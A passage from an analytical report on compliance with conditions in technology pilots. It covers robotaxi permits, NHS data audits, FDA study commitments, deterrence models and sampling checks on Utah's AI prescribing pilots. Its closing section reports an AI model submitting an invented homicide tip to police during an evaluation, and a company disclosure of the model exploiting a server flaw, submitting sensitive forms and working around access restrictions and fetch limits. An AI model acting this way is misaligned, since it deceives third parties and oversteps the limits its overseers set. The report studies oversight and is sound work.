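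## How often conditions are broken

Calculating a breach rate requires knowing how many firms had conditions to keep and how many broke one. No public dataset appears to include both numbers for technology pilots as a whole.

The closest thing to a census is Datasphere Initiative's *Bridging governance and growth*, which counts 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries, including 46 run mainly for regulation. Those figures don't show how the firms in the sandboxes behaved. *Global AI Sandboxes* (2025), a tracker from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, records each sandbox's status, level of government, type and context. Even the outcome of a trial can be hard to find. Datasphere Initiative's *AI Sandboxes and the Private Sector* (2026) lists what happens after a sandbox ends among the "persistent questions" for companies.

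A list of scandals cannot show how often conditions are broken, because it leaves out organisations that kept them, such as a company that deleted its records on time. A failure rate calculated from such a list would be close to 100%. The list of health data scandals kept by the campaign group medConfidential is still a good guide to how limits fail.

The list also omits breaches of secret conditions, such as any in the US framework for early access to AI models, and breaches of promises too vague to test. A list of scandals can therefore make compliant firms look rarer than they are and still leave out many breaches.

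### The cases side by side

The table lists the main cases, most of which attracted attention because something went wrong or seemed to. It leaves out the Pentagon's AI contracts because the disputed limits in them applied to the customer rather than the developer.

| Case | Kind of condition | Legal force | Outcome | How it came to light | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, Utah | Reporting, operation, data use | Contract | None found; renegotiation | Monthly reports to the state | None |
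| Cruise, California | Reporting | Permit, federal rules | Breach | Another agency told the DMV | Suspension, about $2.1 million |
| Pony.ai, California | Drivers' records | Permit | Breach | Permit renewal | Revocation, later reinstatement |
| Unnamed company, California | Reporting | Permit | Breach | Annual report never arrived | Suspension |
| Waymo, California freeways | Safe operation | Permit | Shortfall | Road incidents, recall filing | Freeway ban |
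| Uber, San Francisco and Arizona | Reporting, operation | No permit held | Avoidance | Uber operated openly | 16 registrations revoked |
| Tesla, Bay Area rides | Reporting | Charter permit | Avoidance | Regulators' statements | None |
| Tesla Cybercab | Vehicle standards | Statute | Unknown | Federal audit, still open | None so far |
| DeepMind and the Royal Free | Data use | Contract, statute | Breach by the hospital trust; renegotiation | Public complaints | Undertaking and audit |
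| DeepMind's move to Google | Data use | Public pledge | Renegotiation | DeepMind's announcement | None |
| Google and Ascension | Data use | Contract, statute | None found | Newspaper report | None |
| 33 recipients of NHS data | Data use | Contract | Breach | Audits | None lost access |
| Palantir, NHS | Data use | Contract | None found | No finding | None |
| LinkNYC | Delivery, payment | Contract | Breach, shortfall, renegotiation | City testimony, state audit | Small fines |
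| Sidewalk Labs, Toronto | Delivery, data use | Planning agreement | None found | No finding | None |
| Replica, Portland | Delivery of data | Contract | Shortfall | Dispute with the customer | Contract ended |
| San Diego streetlights | Data use | No limit on police use | None found | Residents learned later | None for the supplier |
| Flock Safety, Illinois | Data use | Statute | Breach | State audit | Flock paused its federal pilots |
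| Flock Safety, Mountain View | Data use | Contract | Unknown | Customer's own check | Cameras turned off |
| Bletchley promise on testing | Access for testers | Public pledge | Unknown | Press report | None |
| White House pledges | Testing, security, reporting | Public pledge | Unknown | Researchers' scores | None |
| Seoul safety frameworks | Delivery | Public pledge | Shortfall | Missing documents | None |
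| Anthropic's pause commitment | Operation | Company policy | Withdrawn by Anthropic | Anthropic's announcement | None |
| Anthropic's promises of June 2026 | Reporting, security | Official letter | None found | Commerce Secretary's remark | None |
| OpenAI's limited GPT-5.6 launch | Operation | Official request | None found | OpenAI's announcement | None |

In six of the 25 rows (24%), a company or organisation broke conditions it had accepted. This share cannot be used as a breach rate, because one of the six rows covers 33 organisations and a different choice of cases would have given a different share.

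All six of those breaches were of a statute, permit or contract. None of the four rows for public pledges shows a breach, but this is weak evidence that companies keep their pledges, because no official has the job of ruling on them. A company can therefore have a cleaner record just because its promises were less binding.

### Three sources with a denominator

Three of the sources on these cases do cover a whole group, including members that did nothing newsworthy. Their percentages measure very different things.

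| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV permits | About 5% (3 of 58) | Companies that had a permit suspended or revoked |
| NHS data audits, 2022 | 100% (33 of 33) | Audited organisations that failed to meet at least one term |
| White House scores, 2024 | 52% | Promises that researchers could confirm from what companies published |

The California figure depends heavily on whether it counts permits or companies. An undated CPUC list shows 13 permits for carrying passengers, held by seven companies. Three of the permits, all Cruise's, were suspended. That is 23% of the permits but 14% of the companies.

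It also weights every company equally, regardless of how many miles each has driven. Waymo covered 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. Tesla has logged 562 autonomous test miles in the state since 2016, CBT News reported.

The NHS figure is high partly because data agreements contain many terms, and breaking any one of them counts as a failure. If an agreement has 50 terms and an organisation has a 95% chance of keeping each one, independently of the rest, the chance that it breaks at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

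Some of the failures are small. NHS England's *Data Sharing Audit* recorded one against Cambridge's hospitals and university in 2026 because the auditors had not received evidence of a supplier's contract with Amazon's cloud service. The auditors were told that Amazon offered only its standard terms. GlaxoSmithKline's audit produced 26 findings of all kinds. NHS Digital later closed 25 and rejected the other, which was a suggested improvement. A count of organisations with at least one failure does not show the difference between these two audits.

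Higher is better in the White House scores, but the missing 48% includes promises that companies may have kept in private, so it is not a breach rate. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody set up a way to monitor whether companies kept their promises.

### Studies that drug companies owe

Medicine has a much longer record of promises that companies must keep after they receive permission. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, it can require the company to do further studies, for example to investigate a possible side effect or test the drug in children. Companies also agree in writing to some studies that no law requires. The drug is usually already on sale while these studies are under way, so the company has less to gain from finishing them quickly.

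On 30 September 2024, companies had 1,636 required studies outstanding, according to FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*. Of these, 1,147 (70%) were on schedule and 489 (30%) were not. But the on-schedule group included 616 studies that had not started and were not yet due to start. Because these studies could not yet be late, counting them as on schedule makes the industry's record look better than it is.

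Following one year's studies over time gives a better picture. The table shows where those from the 2018 fiscal year stood in September 2024.

| Status | Required studies (316) | Agreed studies (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 112 (35%) | 69 (69%) |
| FDA released the company | 64 (20%) | 13 (13%) |
| Behind schedule | 75 (24%) | 10 (10%) |
| Final report submitted | 19 (6%) | 6 (6%) |
| Under way and on schedule | 33 (10%) | 2 (2%) |
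| Not yet due to start | 13 (4%) | 0 |

Companies finished the studies they had agreed to about twice as often as those the law required. The required studies were probably harder. For instance, 252 of the 489 that were off schedule in 2024 were trials in children. The difference in completion rates therefore doesn't show that voluntary promises work better.

A late study is not always a breach either. The FDA generally measures delay against the original timetable, even when it has accepted that the company needs more time. A company that misses a deadline for a required safety study breaks the law unless it can show good cause, and the 30% includes late studies whether or not the company had good cause.

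Missing reports are easier to judge. Companies owed the FDA 750 annual progress reports in the 2024 fiscal year. The agency received 583 (78%) on time and 66 (9%) late. The other 101 (13%) did not arrive during the year.

The FDA's *Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* tracks required and promised studies that were still open in September 2007. By the end of 2024, the agency's main drug centre had closed 98% of its 1,553 studies, but companies had fulfilled only 1,119 (72%). The FDA had released them from 406 (26%), and the other 28 were still open 17 years later.

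The agency can release a company because a study is no longer feasible or useful, or because the drug has left the market. These can be good reasons, but the public still does not get the promised evidence, and a regulator that reported only the 98% would hide that.

When the FDA first reviewed this backlog, the status of 39 studies was unclear from the documents, and another 30 were not in its database.

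### Infrastructure contracts that governments rewrote

LinkNYC's contract changed twice in seven years, which infrastructure economists would not find unusual. Guasch (2013) compiled data on more than 1,000 concessions in Latin America and the Caribbean from 1985 to 2000. In a concession, a government lets a private company run a service such as a water system or toll road for a fixed period, often on condition that it invests a certain amount. Guasch counted a change as a renegotiation only if it was significant and the contract had not provided for it, so scheduled price rises did not count.

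An update by Guasch, Benitez and colleagues (2014), in *The Renegotiation of PPP Contracts*, a draft paper, found higher rates.

| | 1985–2000 | 2014 update |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 30% (41.5% without telecoms) | 68% |
| Electricity | 9.7% | 41% |
| Transport | 54.7% | 78% |
| Water and sanitation | 74.4% | 87% |
| Average time from award to renegotiation | 2.2 years | 1 year |

Many of these contracts were meant to last 15 to 30 years. The company asked to renegotiate in 61% of cases, the government in 26% and both together in 13%. In the earlier data, 69% of renegotiated contracts gave the company more time to invest, and 62% cut the amount it had to invest. Prices rose in 62% and fell in 19%. Most of the common changes helped the company, though some changes favoured the public.

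Governments and companies renegotiated 17% of concessions where a regulator existed and 61% where none did, although countries and industries with a regulator probably differed in other ways too. Contracts that set required investments changed more often (70%) than those that set performance targets (18%).

A low renegotiation rate can also mean that the original terms were too favourable to the company. Outside telecoms, the parties renegotiated 46% of concessions that companies had won through competitive bidding, but only 8% of those that officials had negotiated directly with one company. Guasch explains that companies in direct talks got such favourable terms at the start that they had less reason to ask for more. The same caution applies to DeepMind's undemanding first agreement with the Royal Free.

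Guasch and colleagues found that governments had cancelled only about 5% of projects. They also note that no official data on renegotiations exist, so even in this much older field, researchers have to compile the data themselves.

The Global Infrastructure Hub found renegotiations in 48 of 146 projects worldwide, or 33%. The share rose with project age, from almost 20% by the fourth year to 45% by the tenth. The White House pledges are just over three years old and Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department are five months old, so a clean record so far is less reassuring than it would be after ten years.

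Both sides agreed to the changes counted in these concession figures, so the figures are not breach rates. They are the best available warning that companies may escape conditions of delivery without breaking them.

### From known breaches to actual ones

Officials discover only some breaches. If they never blame a firm wrongly, the relationship is simple:

observed rate = true rate × detection rate

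Suppose a state has issued 40 permits and knows of breaches under three of them. The observed rate is 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%. If officials discover three in ten breaches, the true rate is 7.5% ÷ 0.3, or 25%. Ten of the 40 permit-holders would have broken a condition, and officials would have missed seven of them.

The table shows how the answer changes with the detection rate. The last column gives the same calculation for California's three companies out of 58.

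| Detection rate | True rate in the example (3 of 40) | True rate in California (3 of 58) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.5% | 5% |
| 75% | 10% | 7% |
| 50% | 15% | 10% |
| 30% | 25% | 17% |
| 15% | 50% | 34% |
| 10% | 75% | 52% |

The estimate is most sensitive to the detection rate when monitoring is worst. In the example, a fall in detection from 100% to 75% raises the estimate by 2.5 percentage points, while a fall from 15% to 10% raises it by 25. Detection in the example cannot be below 7.5%, because that would require more than 40 permit-holders to be at fault.

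The small sample adds to the uncertainty. With three breaches among 40 permits, a standard 95% confidence interval for the observed rate runs from about 1.6% to 20%. Even if officials knew they caught exactly three in ten breaches, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 68%.

Accounting for wrongful findings would lower the estimate. If officials also blamed 2% of the firms that had kept their conditions, the true rate in the example would be about 20% instead of 25%.

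Under this formula, better monitoring can also make an industry look worse. Suppose 20% of firms break a condition in each of two states. The first state inspects firms closely and catches 90% of breaches, so its observed rate is 18%. The second waits for firms to confess and catches 15%, so its observed rate is 3%. Someone comparing only the observed rates would probably conclude that firms in the second state comply better, even though the true rates are the same. This is one reason not to conclude from the 5% and 100% above that robotaxi companies behave better than users of NHS data.

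### The range the evidence supports

No study appears to have measured how often breaches are detected in technology pilots, but there are signs that the rate can be low. According to the California State Assembly, San Francisco's transport authority warned in January 2023 that probably only a fraction of stalled robotaxis were reported. Most of the reports concerned stalls late at night, when few people were around to notice, and many witnesses would not think to call 911. A stalled car is not necessarily a breach, but it is much easier to notice than a misleading report from a developer.

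The evidence therefore supports different ranges for different questions:

- **Breaches that cost a company its permit:** about 5% of California's permit-holders are known to have committed one. If the DMV detects at least three in ten, the true figure is between 5% and 17%. That assumption is plausible for serious breaches, since crashes and renewals bring some of them to light, but nobody has tested it. At a detection rate of 10%, the figure would be about half.
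- **Any breach of a detailed agreement:** probably most organisations commit one. If NHS Digital had picked its 33 at random, the rate among all recipients would very likely be at least 89%, though it may have picked riskier ones.
- **Late or weakened promises of delivery:** somewhere between a quarter and two-thirds is a reasonable expectation, based on the drug studies and concessions. Firms in those industries differ from AI developers, so this is a rough guide.

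We can't estimate how often frontier AI developers break their conditions. No regulator, court or auditor has publicly found that a developer broke one of the commitments in the table, but almost nobody has been able to check. If half of the 16 companies that signed the White House pledges had broken one, and outsiders had a 5% chance of proving it in each case, there would still be about a two in three chance that the public record showed no breach.

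## Why conditions are broken

The older cases show several reasons why firms break conditions, though nobody knows how often AI developers do so. Some firms had more to gain from a breach than to lose. Others failed to comply because of confusion, faulty engineering or a change of owner. Governments that want better compliance often start by raising fines, which address only some of these causes.

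### When a breach pays

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave economists their standard model of deterrence. It assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from the alternatives. Becker meant the model to cover tax evasion, white-collar crime and traffic violations as well as robbery, so it also suits permits and contracts. In its simplest form, a breach pays when:

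G > p × F

- G is the gain: what the firm gets by breaking the condition, beyond what it would get by keeping it.
- p is the chance that an authority both discovers the breach and punishes it.
- F is the full penalty in money, including fines, lost permission and lost business.

The formula averages two outcomes. If Y is the income from the breach, the firm keeps Y − F when it is punished and Y when it escapes. The average is p(Y − F) + (1 − p)Y, or Y − pF, which the firm compares with what it could earn lawfully. This assumes that the firm cares only about the average. A firm that fears large losses is easier to deter, and one that likes to gamble is harder.

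Suppose a firm can save $1 million by skipping a safety test, with a one in ten chance of a $5 million fine. The expected penalty is $500,000, so on average the firm gains by skipping the test. A regulator could deter the firm by raising the fine above $10 million or the chance of punishment above 20%. Both changes have the same effect on the expected penalty, but Becker noted that people with experience of the courts commonly think the chance of punishment matters more than its severity.

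Officials may punish far fewer breaches than they detect, and better detection does little if they rarely act on what they find. The NHS audits that the BMJ investigated found many breaches, but no organisation lost access to the data.

### What Cruise stood to lose

Cruise's three money penalties for its incomplete accounts of the 2023 crash came to $2,112,500. The table compares them with other sums.

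| Item | Amount | Multiple of the penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Three money penalties | $2.1 million | 1 |
| Cash used by Cruise's operations per day, 2023 | $5.3 million | 2.5 |
| Restructuring charges at Cruise, 2023 | $0.5 billion | About 240 |
| Yearly revenue planned by 2025 | $1 billion | About 470 |
| Cruise's total costs, 2023 | $3.6 billion | About 1,700 |

The figures for costs and cash come from GM (2024), the annual results of Cruise's parent company, General Motors. The restructuring charges come from GM's annual report, and the revenue target comes from WBHM's *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle*.

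The penalties amounted to about 0.06% of Cruise's costs that year and equaled ten hours of its cash spending. Even if Cruise had been certain of paying them, they could have deterred only a breach worth less than $2.1 million. With a one in ten chance of punishment, that limit falls to about $211,000. Cruise had much more than that at stake in San Francisco, where the CPUC had approved its larger service less than two months before the crash.

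The risk of losing its permit could deter a company like Cruise. If a suspension costs $500 million, even a 1 in 200 chance of one has an expected cost of $2.5 million, which is more than all three fines combined.

The $500 million is only a rough guide to what the suspension cost. Cruise also chose to pause its driving nationwide, and CBT News reported that it laid off 24% of its workforce. The suspension alone did not end the business. GM still spent $1.7 billion on Cruise in 2024, according to IoT World Today. When it stopped funding the robotaxis that December, GM (2024) blamed the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016, WBHM reported, so GM might have stopped funding it even without the suspension.

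Threatening to suspend a firm's permit can encourage it to hide problems. The DMV suspended Cruise partly because it considered the cars unsafe, and it could have done so even if Cruise had described the dragging at their first meeting. A firm that expects to lose its permit even if it tells the truth has a reason to hide the facts, because it might not get caught. To deter concealment, a regulator has to treat firms it catches lying much more harshly than firms that confess.

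Cruise's conduct also fits Becker's model badly. It gave other agencies the full video the day after the crash, so the DMV was very likely to hear about the dragging. A company weighing gains against risks would have corrected its account to the DMV that evening. Becker did not assume that offenders calculate perfectly, but this mistake was so large that other causes probably mattered more.

### How bargaining power shifts

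Whether a public body can impose a penalty also depends on its bargaining power. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how bargaining power shifts between multinational companies and the countries where they invest. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) summarises the theory. At first the company has the advantage, because the government wants the investment and the company can go elsewhere. Once the company has built a mine, for example, it cannot move it, so the government can demand better terms. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain".

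The shift does not happen in every industry. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* reports strong evidence for it in industries such as mining. But the study found no such built-in shift in its data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. One likely reason is that a factory keeps needing new technology from its parent company, while a mine can often produce without it.

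Technology pilots can reverse Vernon's pattern. A public body has the most power before it signs, when it can still choose another supplier or none. After a few years, its staff have learned the system and the public relies on it. New York could have picked a different company in 2014, but by 2019 it could not let CityBridge fail without risking services that residents already used.

New York had no easy way to run CityBridge's kiosk network itself, although Vernon's theory might have predicted that the city would gain power over the company because the kiosks stood on city pavements. A government can hire engineers to operate a mine, but software needs constant maintenance from people who know it, and often from the company that owns it.

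California was in a better position with Cruise. Passengers could take an ordinary taxi or another company's robotaxi, so the state could suspend Cruise's service without leaving people stranded. Governments that want to be able to do the same need a working alternative in place before a developer breaks a condition.

A government's dependence on a firm lowers the chance of punishment in Becker's formula, because officials who find a breach may be afraid to act on it. It also gives the firm a good opportunity to renegotiate. Companies asked for most of the changes in the Latin American concessions that Guasch studied. This is what one would expect if companies often gained power after signing, though it does not prove that the governments were dependent.

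### Growing first and changing the law afterwards

Some firms try to make themselves hard to stop. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) applies its title to businesses whose plans depend heavily on changing the law, including Airbnb, Uber and Tesla.

Such a firm may launch its product when it is unclear whether the rules forbid it. It then expands quickly, hoping to become "too big to ban" before regulators respond. If they try to stop it, the firm asks its users to pressure politicians. Uber, for example, used its app to connect customers with petitions, as Pollman and Barry (2017) describe in a summary for an Oxford law blog.

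A firm with this plan treats a fine as part of the cost of changing the law. It also expects serious punishment to become less likely as it grows, because a ban would upset more people. A penalty that would stop the firm in its first month may have little effect two years later.

Uber's self-driving launch in San Francisco shows how the strategy can fail. The DMV stopped the service after a week, before many people relied on the cars. Tesla's Bay Area service has had much longer to win regular users.

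Pollman and Barry do not condemn the practice in every case, because some old rules deserve to change, such as a requirement that driverless cars have a brake pedal. But they warn that these companies will generally use their political power to benefit themselves rather than society.

A firm that grows too big to ban is a particular problem in a pilot, which is supposed to produce evidence before a government commits itself. If the firm reaches that size before the evidence arrives, its growth has largely decided whether the government will let it continue.

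### Causes other than a calculated gain

Vague or inconsistent wording can leave a firm unsure what it has to do. Doctronic's contract, for example, counted patients, but Utah officials later described the rule as allowing advance checks to end after 250 prescriptions. Doctronic could have followed the officials' version and still broken its contract. Such wording also lets a firm acting in bad faith choose whichever reading suits it.

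A firm may also try to meet a condition but fail for technical reasons, as Waymo did when its software fix for construction zones was inadequate. Engineers can miss a problem caused by several errors at once. In the 2023 crash, according to Cruise, the car wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error also kept it from recognising that it was already in the outermost lane.

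Poor internal communication helps explain why Cruise's incomplete account lasted so long. According to software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the report by Cruise's lawyers, Quinn Emanuel, an engineer described the second movement in a chat channel with 77 employees at 3:45 a.m. on the night of the crash. But the paralegal who filed Cruise's second report to NHTSA left out the dragging because nobody had said the report needed it. Staff had also abandoned the company's plan for handling such incidents, reportedly because it required too much manual work.

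The problem may have gone beyond one crash. Cruise said in its settlement with NHTSA that it had reviewed its past reports and amended four to add necessary details about the driving system's role or performance.

Confusion does not explain everything Cruise did. At 6:45 that morning, its chief executive and its head of communications discussed whether to correct the company's press statement or share the full video with the media, and decided to do neither. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, also points out that the lawyers' clients included GM, and that their report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. The report is therefore better evidence of what went wrong inside Cruise than of any pressure from its owner.

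Luu thinks Cruise behaved normally for a technology company and was probably more open than most large ones. If so, firms that move from ordinary software into safety-critical work may break reporting rules simply by carrying on as before.

When a product changes owners, the people who made promises about it may no longer run it. DeepMind had reassured patients about Streams, but it no longer ran the product after the Streams team moved to Google.

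Competition increases what a firm can gain by breaking a condition, because a firm that keeps a burdensome condition may lose business to one that does not. Anthropic gave competition as a main reason for withdrawing its commitment to pause. A firm can make this argument sincerely, but it is also a convenient one, since almost any firm with competitors could make it.

Public bodies cause some failures themselves. According to medConfidential, the health-data company Harvey Walsh faced no lasting sanction even after two bad audits. A firm that sees others escape punishment has less reason to spend money on compliance. Public bodies can also change a project's purpose, as San Diego did with its streetlight cameras.

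### Why firms often comply anyway

Firms keep many promises that no regulator enforces. Stewart Macaulay interviewed business people and lawyers, mostly in Wisconsin, for *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), and found that companies seldom sued each other over broken agreements. They usually kept their word because they wanted to do business again and cared about their reputations in the trade.

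Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler put a similar idea into mathematical form in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). In their model, customers pay a higher price to a firm they trust, and stop buying if it cheats. Roughly, the firm keeps its promise when:

m ÷ r > G

Here, m is the extra profit the firm earns each year from being trusted, r is the yearly interest rate, and G is the one-off gain from cheating. If trust is worth $10 million a year and the interest rate is 10%, cheating would lose the firm future profits worth $100 million today, so it would cheat only if it gained more than that.

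Klein and Leffler assumed that all customers would learn about the cheating. If there were only a 5% chance of that, the expected loss would be $5 million, and the firm would gain from cheating much more often. Reputational damage is therefore part of F in Becker's formula, and secrecy weakens it as a deterrent just as it weakens a fine.

Reputation best deters a firm from breaking conditions when breaches are easy to see, the firm wants more business from the same partners, and those partners can switch to another firm. Most of this is true of Doctronic. It hopes to move from renewing prescriptions to issuing new ones, Utah checks its monthly reports, and the state can end the agreement at any time. If the company committed a serious breach, it could lose its next product as well as its current one.

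Reputation is a much weaker reason to keep conditions when a firm has little future to protect. CityBridge was running out of money by 2019, so good relations with New York ten years later were worth little to it. Reputation also matters less when the customer cannot leave, or when the people at risk are not customers. Patients whose records a firm misuses, for example, are usually not its customers, so they cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere.

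Concern for reputation can even cause a breach. Cruise's leaders focused on the human driver's fault to protect the company's name. One executive complained in a message that colleagues were "so afraid of releasing an exonerating video". Fear of bad publicity gives firms a reason to be safe, but also to hide accidents if they think they can.

### What a larger penalty would change

The table shows how far a larger penalty would address each cause. Some of the cases are not breaches but illustrate how a cause works.

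| Cause | Case | Would a larger penalty help? |
|---|---|---|
| The breach pays | CityBridge's missing kiosks, with damages capped at $1 million a year | Yes, if the firm can pay and expects to have to |
| Commercial rivalry | Anthropic's pause commitment | Yes, if its rivals face the same penalty |
| Growing before the law changes | Uber in San Francisco | Yes, if it comes early |
| Poor internal communication | Cruise's second crash report | Partly, by giving managers a reason to improve reporting before a crisis |
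| Technical failure | Waymo's freeway fix | Partly, by encouraging more testing |
| Change of ownership | DeepMind's move to Google | Only if the condition binds the new owner |
| Vague wording | Doctronic's 250 rule | No, because the firm still would not know what to do |
| Dependence on the firm | New York's reliance on CityBridge | No, because officials would be afraid to use it |
| Lax enforcement | Harvey Walsh's NHS data | No, because officials already fail to use the penalties they have |
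| The public body's change of purpose | San Diego's streetlights | No, because the firm did not make the decision |

A larger penalty can also make matters worse if the regulator relies on the firm's own reports. Waymo told NHTSA about more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. If each one had carried a ruinous fine, the company would have had a strong reason to report fewer.

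## Detecting breaches of frontier AI commitments

Regulators depend less on a firm's own reports when they can check its conduct themselves. This requires a condition specific enough to test and evidence the firm does not fully control.

### The parts of a testable condition

A testable condition has five parts: a named actor, a measurable act, a deadline, evidence of whether the actor complied, and someone to check it. California's rule that robotaxi companies must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds has most of these, including evidence from phone logs. Anthropic's promise to the Commerce Department to report malicious activity has far fewer, at least in its public form. The table rewrites that promise as a testable condition, using illustrative numbers. CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, would check compliance.

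| Part | Public form of the promise | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anthropic | The company's head of security or a named deputy |
| Act | Report malicious activity | Report every attempt to use a model to break into a hospital, utility or government network, or to make a biological weapon |
| Deadline | None | First notice within 72 hours after staff confirm the attempt or seven days after software flags it, whichever is sooner; full report within 15 days |
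| Evidence | None | A log of every flagged case, with times and decisions, kept for two years |
| Checker | None | CAISI compares 60 flagged cases each quarter with the reports it received |

Suppose software flags an attack on a hospital on 1 March and an employee confirms it at 9 a.m. on 3 March. The first notice is due by 9 a.m. on 6 March. If CAISI later finds the case in the log but never received a notice, it can record a breach without proving that anyone meant to hide the attack.

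The seven-day limit stops the company from delaying a report by delaying confirmation. Staff could still dismiss a false alarm within the week, but they would have to record why, and CAISI's sample should include dismissed alarms. If the company had wrongly left out 5% of the flagged cases, a random sample of 60 flagged cases would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

The company should also file a signed statement every month, even if it has nothing to report. California's DMV caught one permit-holder because its annual report never arrived, and officials can disprove a false statement more easily than they can work out why a company reported nothing.

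A precise list of reportable threats can miss a new kind of attack. Governments could add a general duty to report any other serious threat, though this would be harder to enforce.

### Nolla Health's three stages

Utah has put numbers like these into its newer AI pilots. In October 2026 it allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. The physicians' role shrinks in three stages, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*:

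1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription in advance.
2. Up to the 500th patient, physicians review the decisions afterwards.
3. After that, they check a sample every week.

Utah added two other pilots at about the same time, one for prescription refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

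Only the first stage can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. The later stages catch mistakes afterward, which is easier to accept for a skin cream than for a heart drug.

### What a sample can catch

Suppose an AI system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong, and a physician reviews *n* of them at random. The chance that the physician sees at least one mistake is:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

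If the error rate is 1%, the chance of at least one error in 100 reviews is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Nolla's physicians would therefore have a 37% chance of seeing no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, even if the system would go on to harm one patient in every hundred.

| Decisions reviewed | Chance of seeing a 1% error | Chance of seeing a 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
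| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

A clean record also doesn't rule out errors. As a rule of thumb, if reviewers find no mistakes in *n* decisions, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. This upper limit is 3% after Nolla's first stage and 0.6% after its second.

The weekly checks could be slow to reveal a problem. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a week, 1% of them were wrong, and physicians checked 20 a week, they would take between five and six weeks on average to find the first error. By then, more than 50 patients would have received a wrong prescription.

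To detect errors, the number of renewals reviewed matters much more than the percentage. Doctronic's contract eventually requires physicians to check 5–10% of renewals each month. In a month with 200 renewals, checking 10% means 20 reviews, which would usually miss an error that occurs in 1% of renewals. With 10,000 renewals, it means 1,000 reviews, which is more than necessary. Utah could fix this by requiring physicians to review at least 300 renewals a month, or every renewal if there are fewer than 300.

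These figures assume that physicians recognise every mistake they see. If they recognise only 80%, they need about 370 reviews instead of 300 for the same 95% chance.

A system can also meet a pass mark while making dangerous errors. One that made a dangerous mistake in 1% of cases could easily reach the 95% agreement required in Utah's newer pilots. Severe errors need their own, much lower limit. Utah's rule that a severe adverse event brings back full human review helps, but it takes effect only after a patient has been harmed.

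Sampling is least effective at catching the rare failures that worry people most about frontier AI. If a model does something once in 10,000 tasks, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

### Doctronic's first results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of the Doctronic pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate.

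Doctronic would therefore fail the 95% test for newer pilots if only the first physician's opinion counts, but pass if either physician's does. The second measure is more generous because a renewal counts as correct even when the two physicians disagree. For the condition to be testable, the state has to specify in advance which measure it will use.

The AI sent the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who judged 31% of these referrals overly cautious. Utah's AI office called such caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*.

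The results are encouraging but limited. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected, so if the AI had failed to ask about a second drug, they might have approved the renewal for the same reason the AI did.

Agreement rates also come from ordinary patients, so they don't show what happens when someone tries to trick the system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that outside testers who tried this found potential vulnerabilities, but it judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

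The pilot also shows how easily secondhand accounts can misstate a check. Fierce Healthcare described the second phase as a 10% sample, but the contract requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. If each patient has one renewal and errors occur in 1% of decisions, a 10% sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one error, while a full review would almost certainly include one.

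The choice of who would check Doctronic's results also caused problems. Doctronic promised in its proposal to share its benchmark results with the state medical board, but the board learned of the agreement only after it was made, according to its letter (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

### The false police tip

Doctronic's physicians at least know which decisions to review. A frontier AI developer may not know that its system has done anything worth reviewing.

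On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

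Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. They then found it in their records, marked as spam. The spam filter had prevented a wasted investigation but also removed the best chance that an outsider would notice the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

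Anthropic disclosed the case two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude had:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted sensitive forms on real websites;
- worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- used link-shortening services to get around limits on which pages it could fetch.

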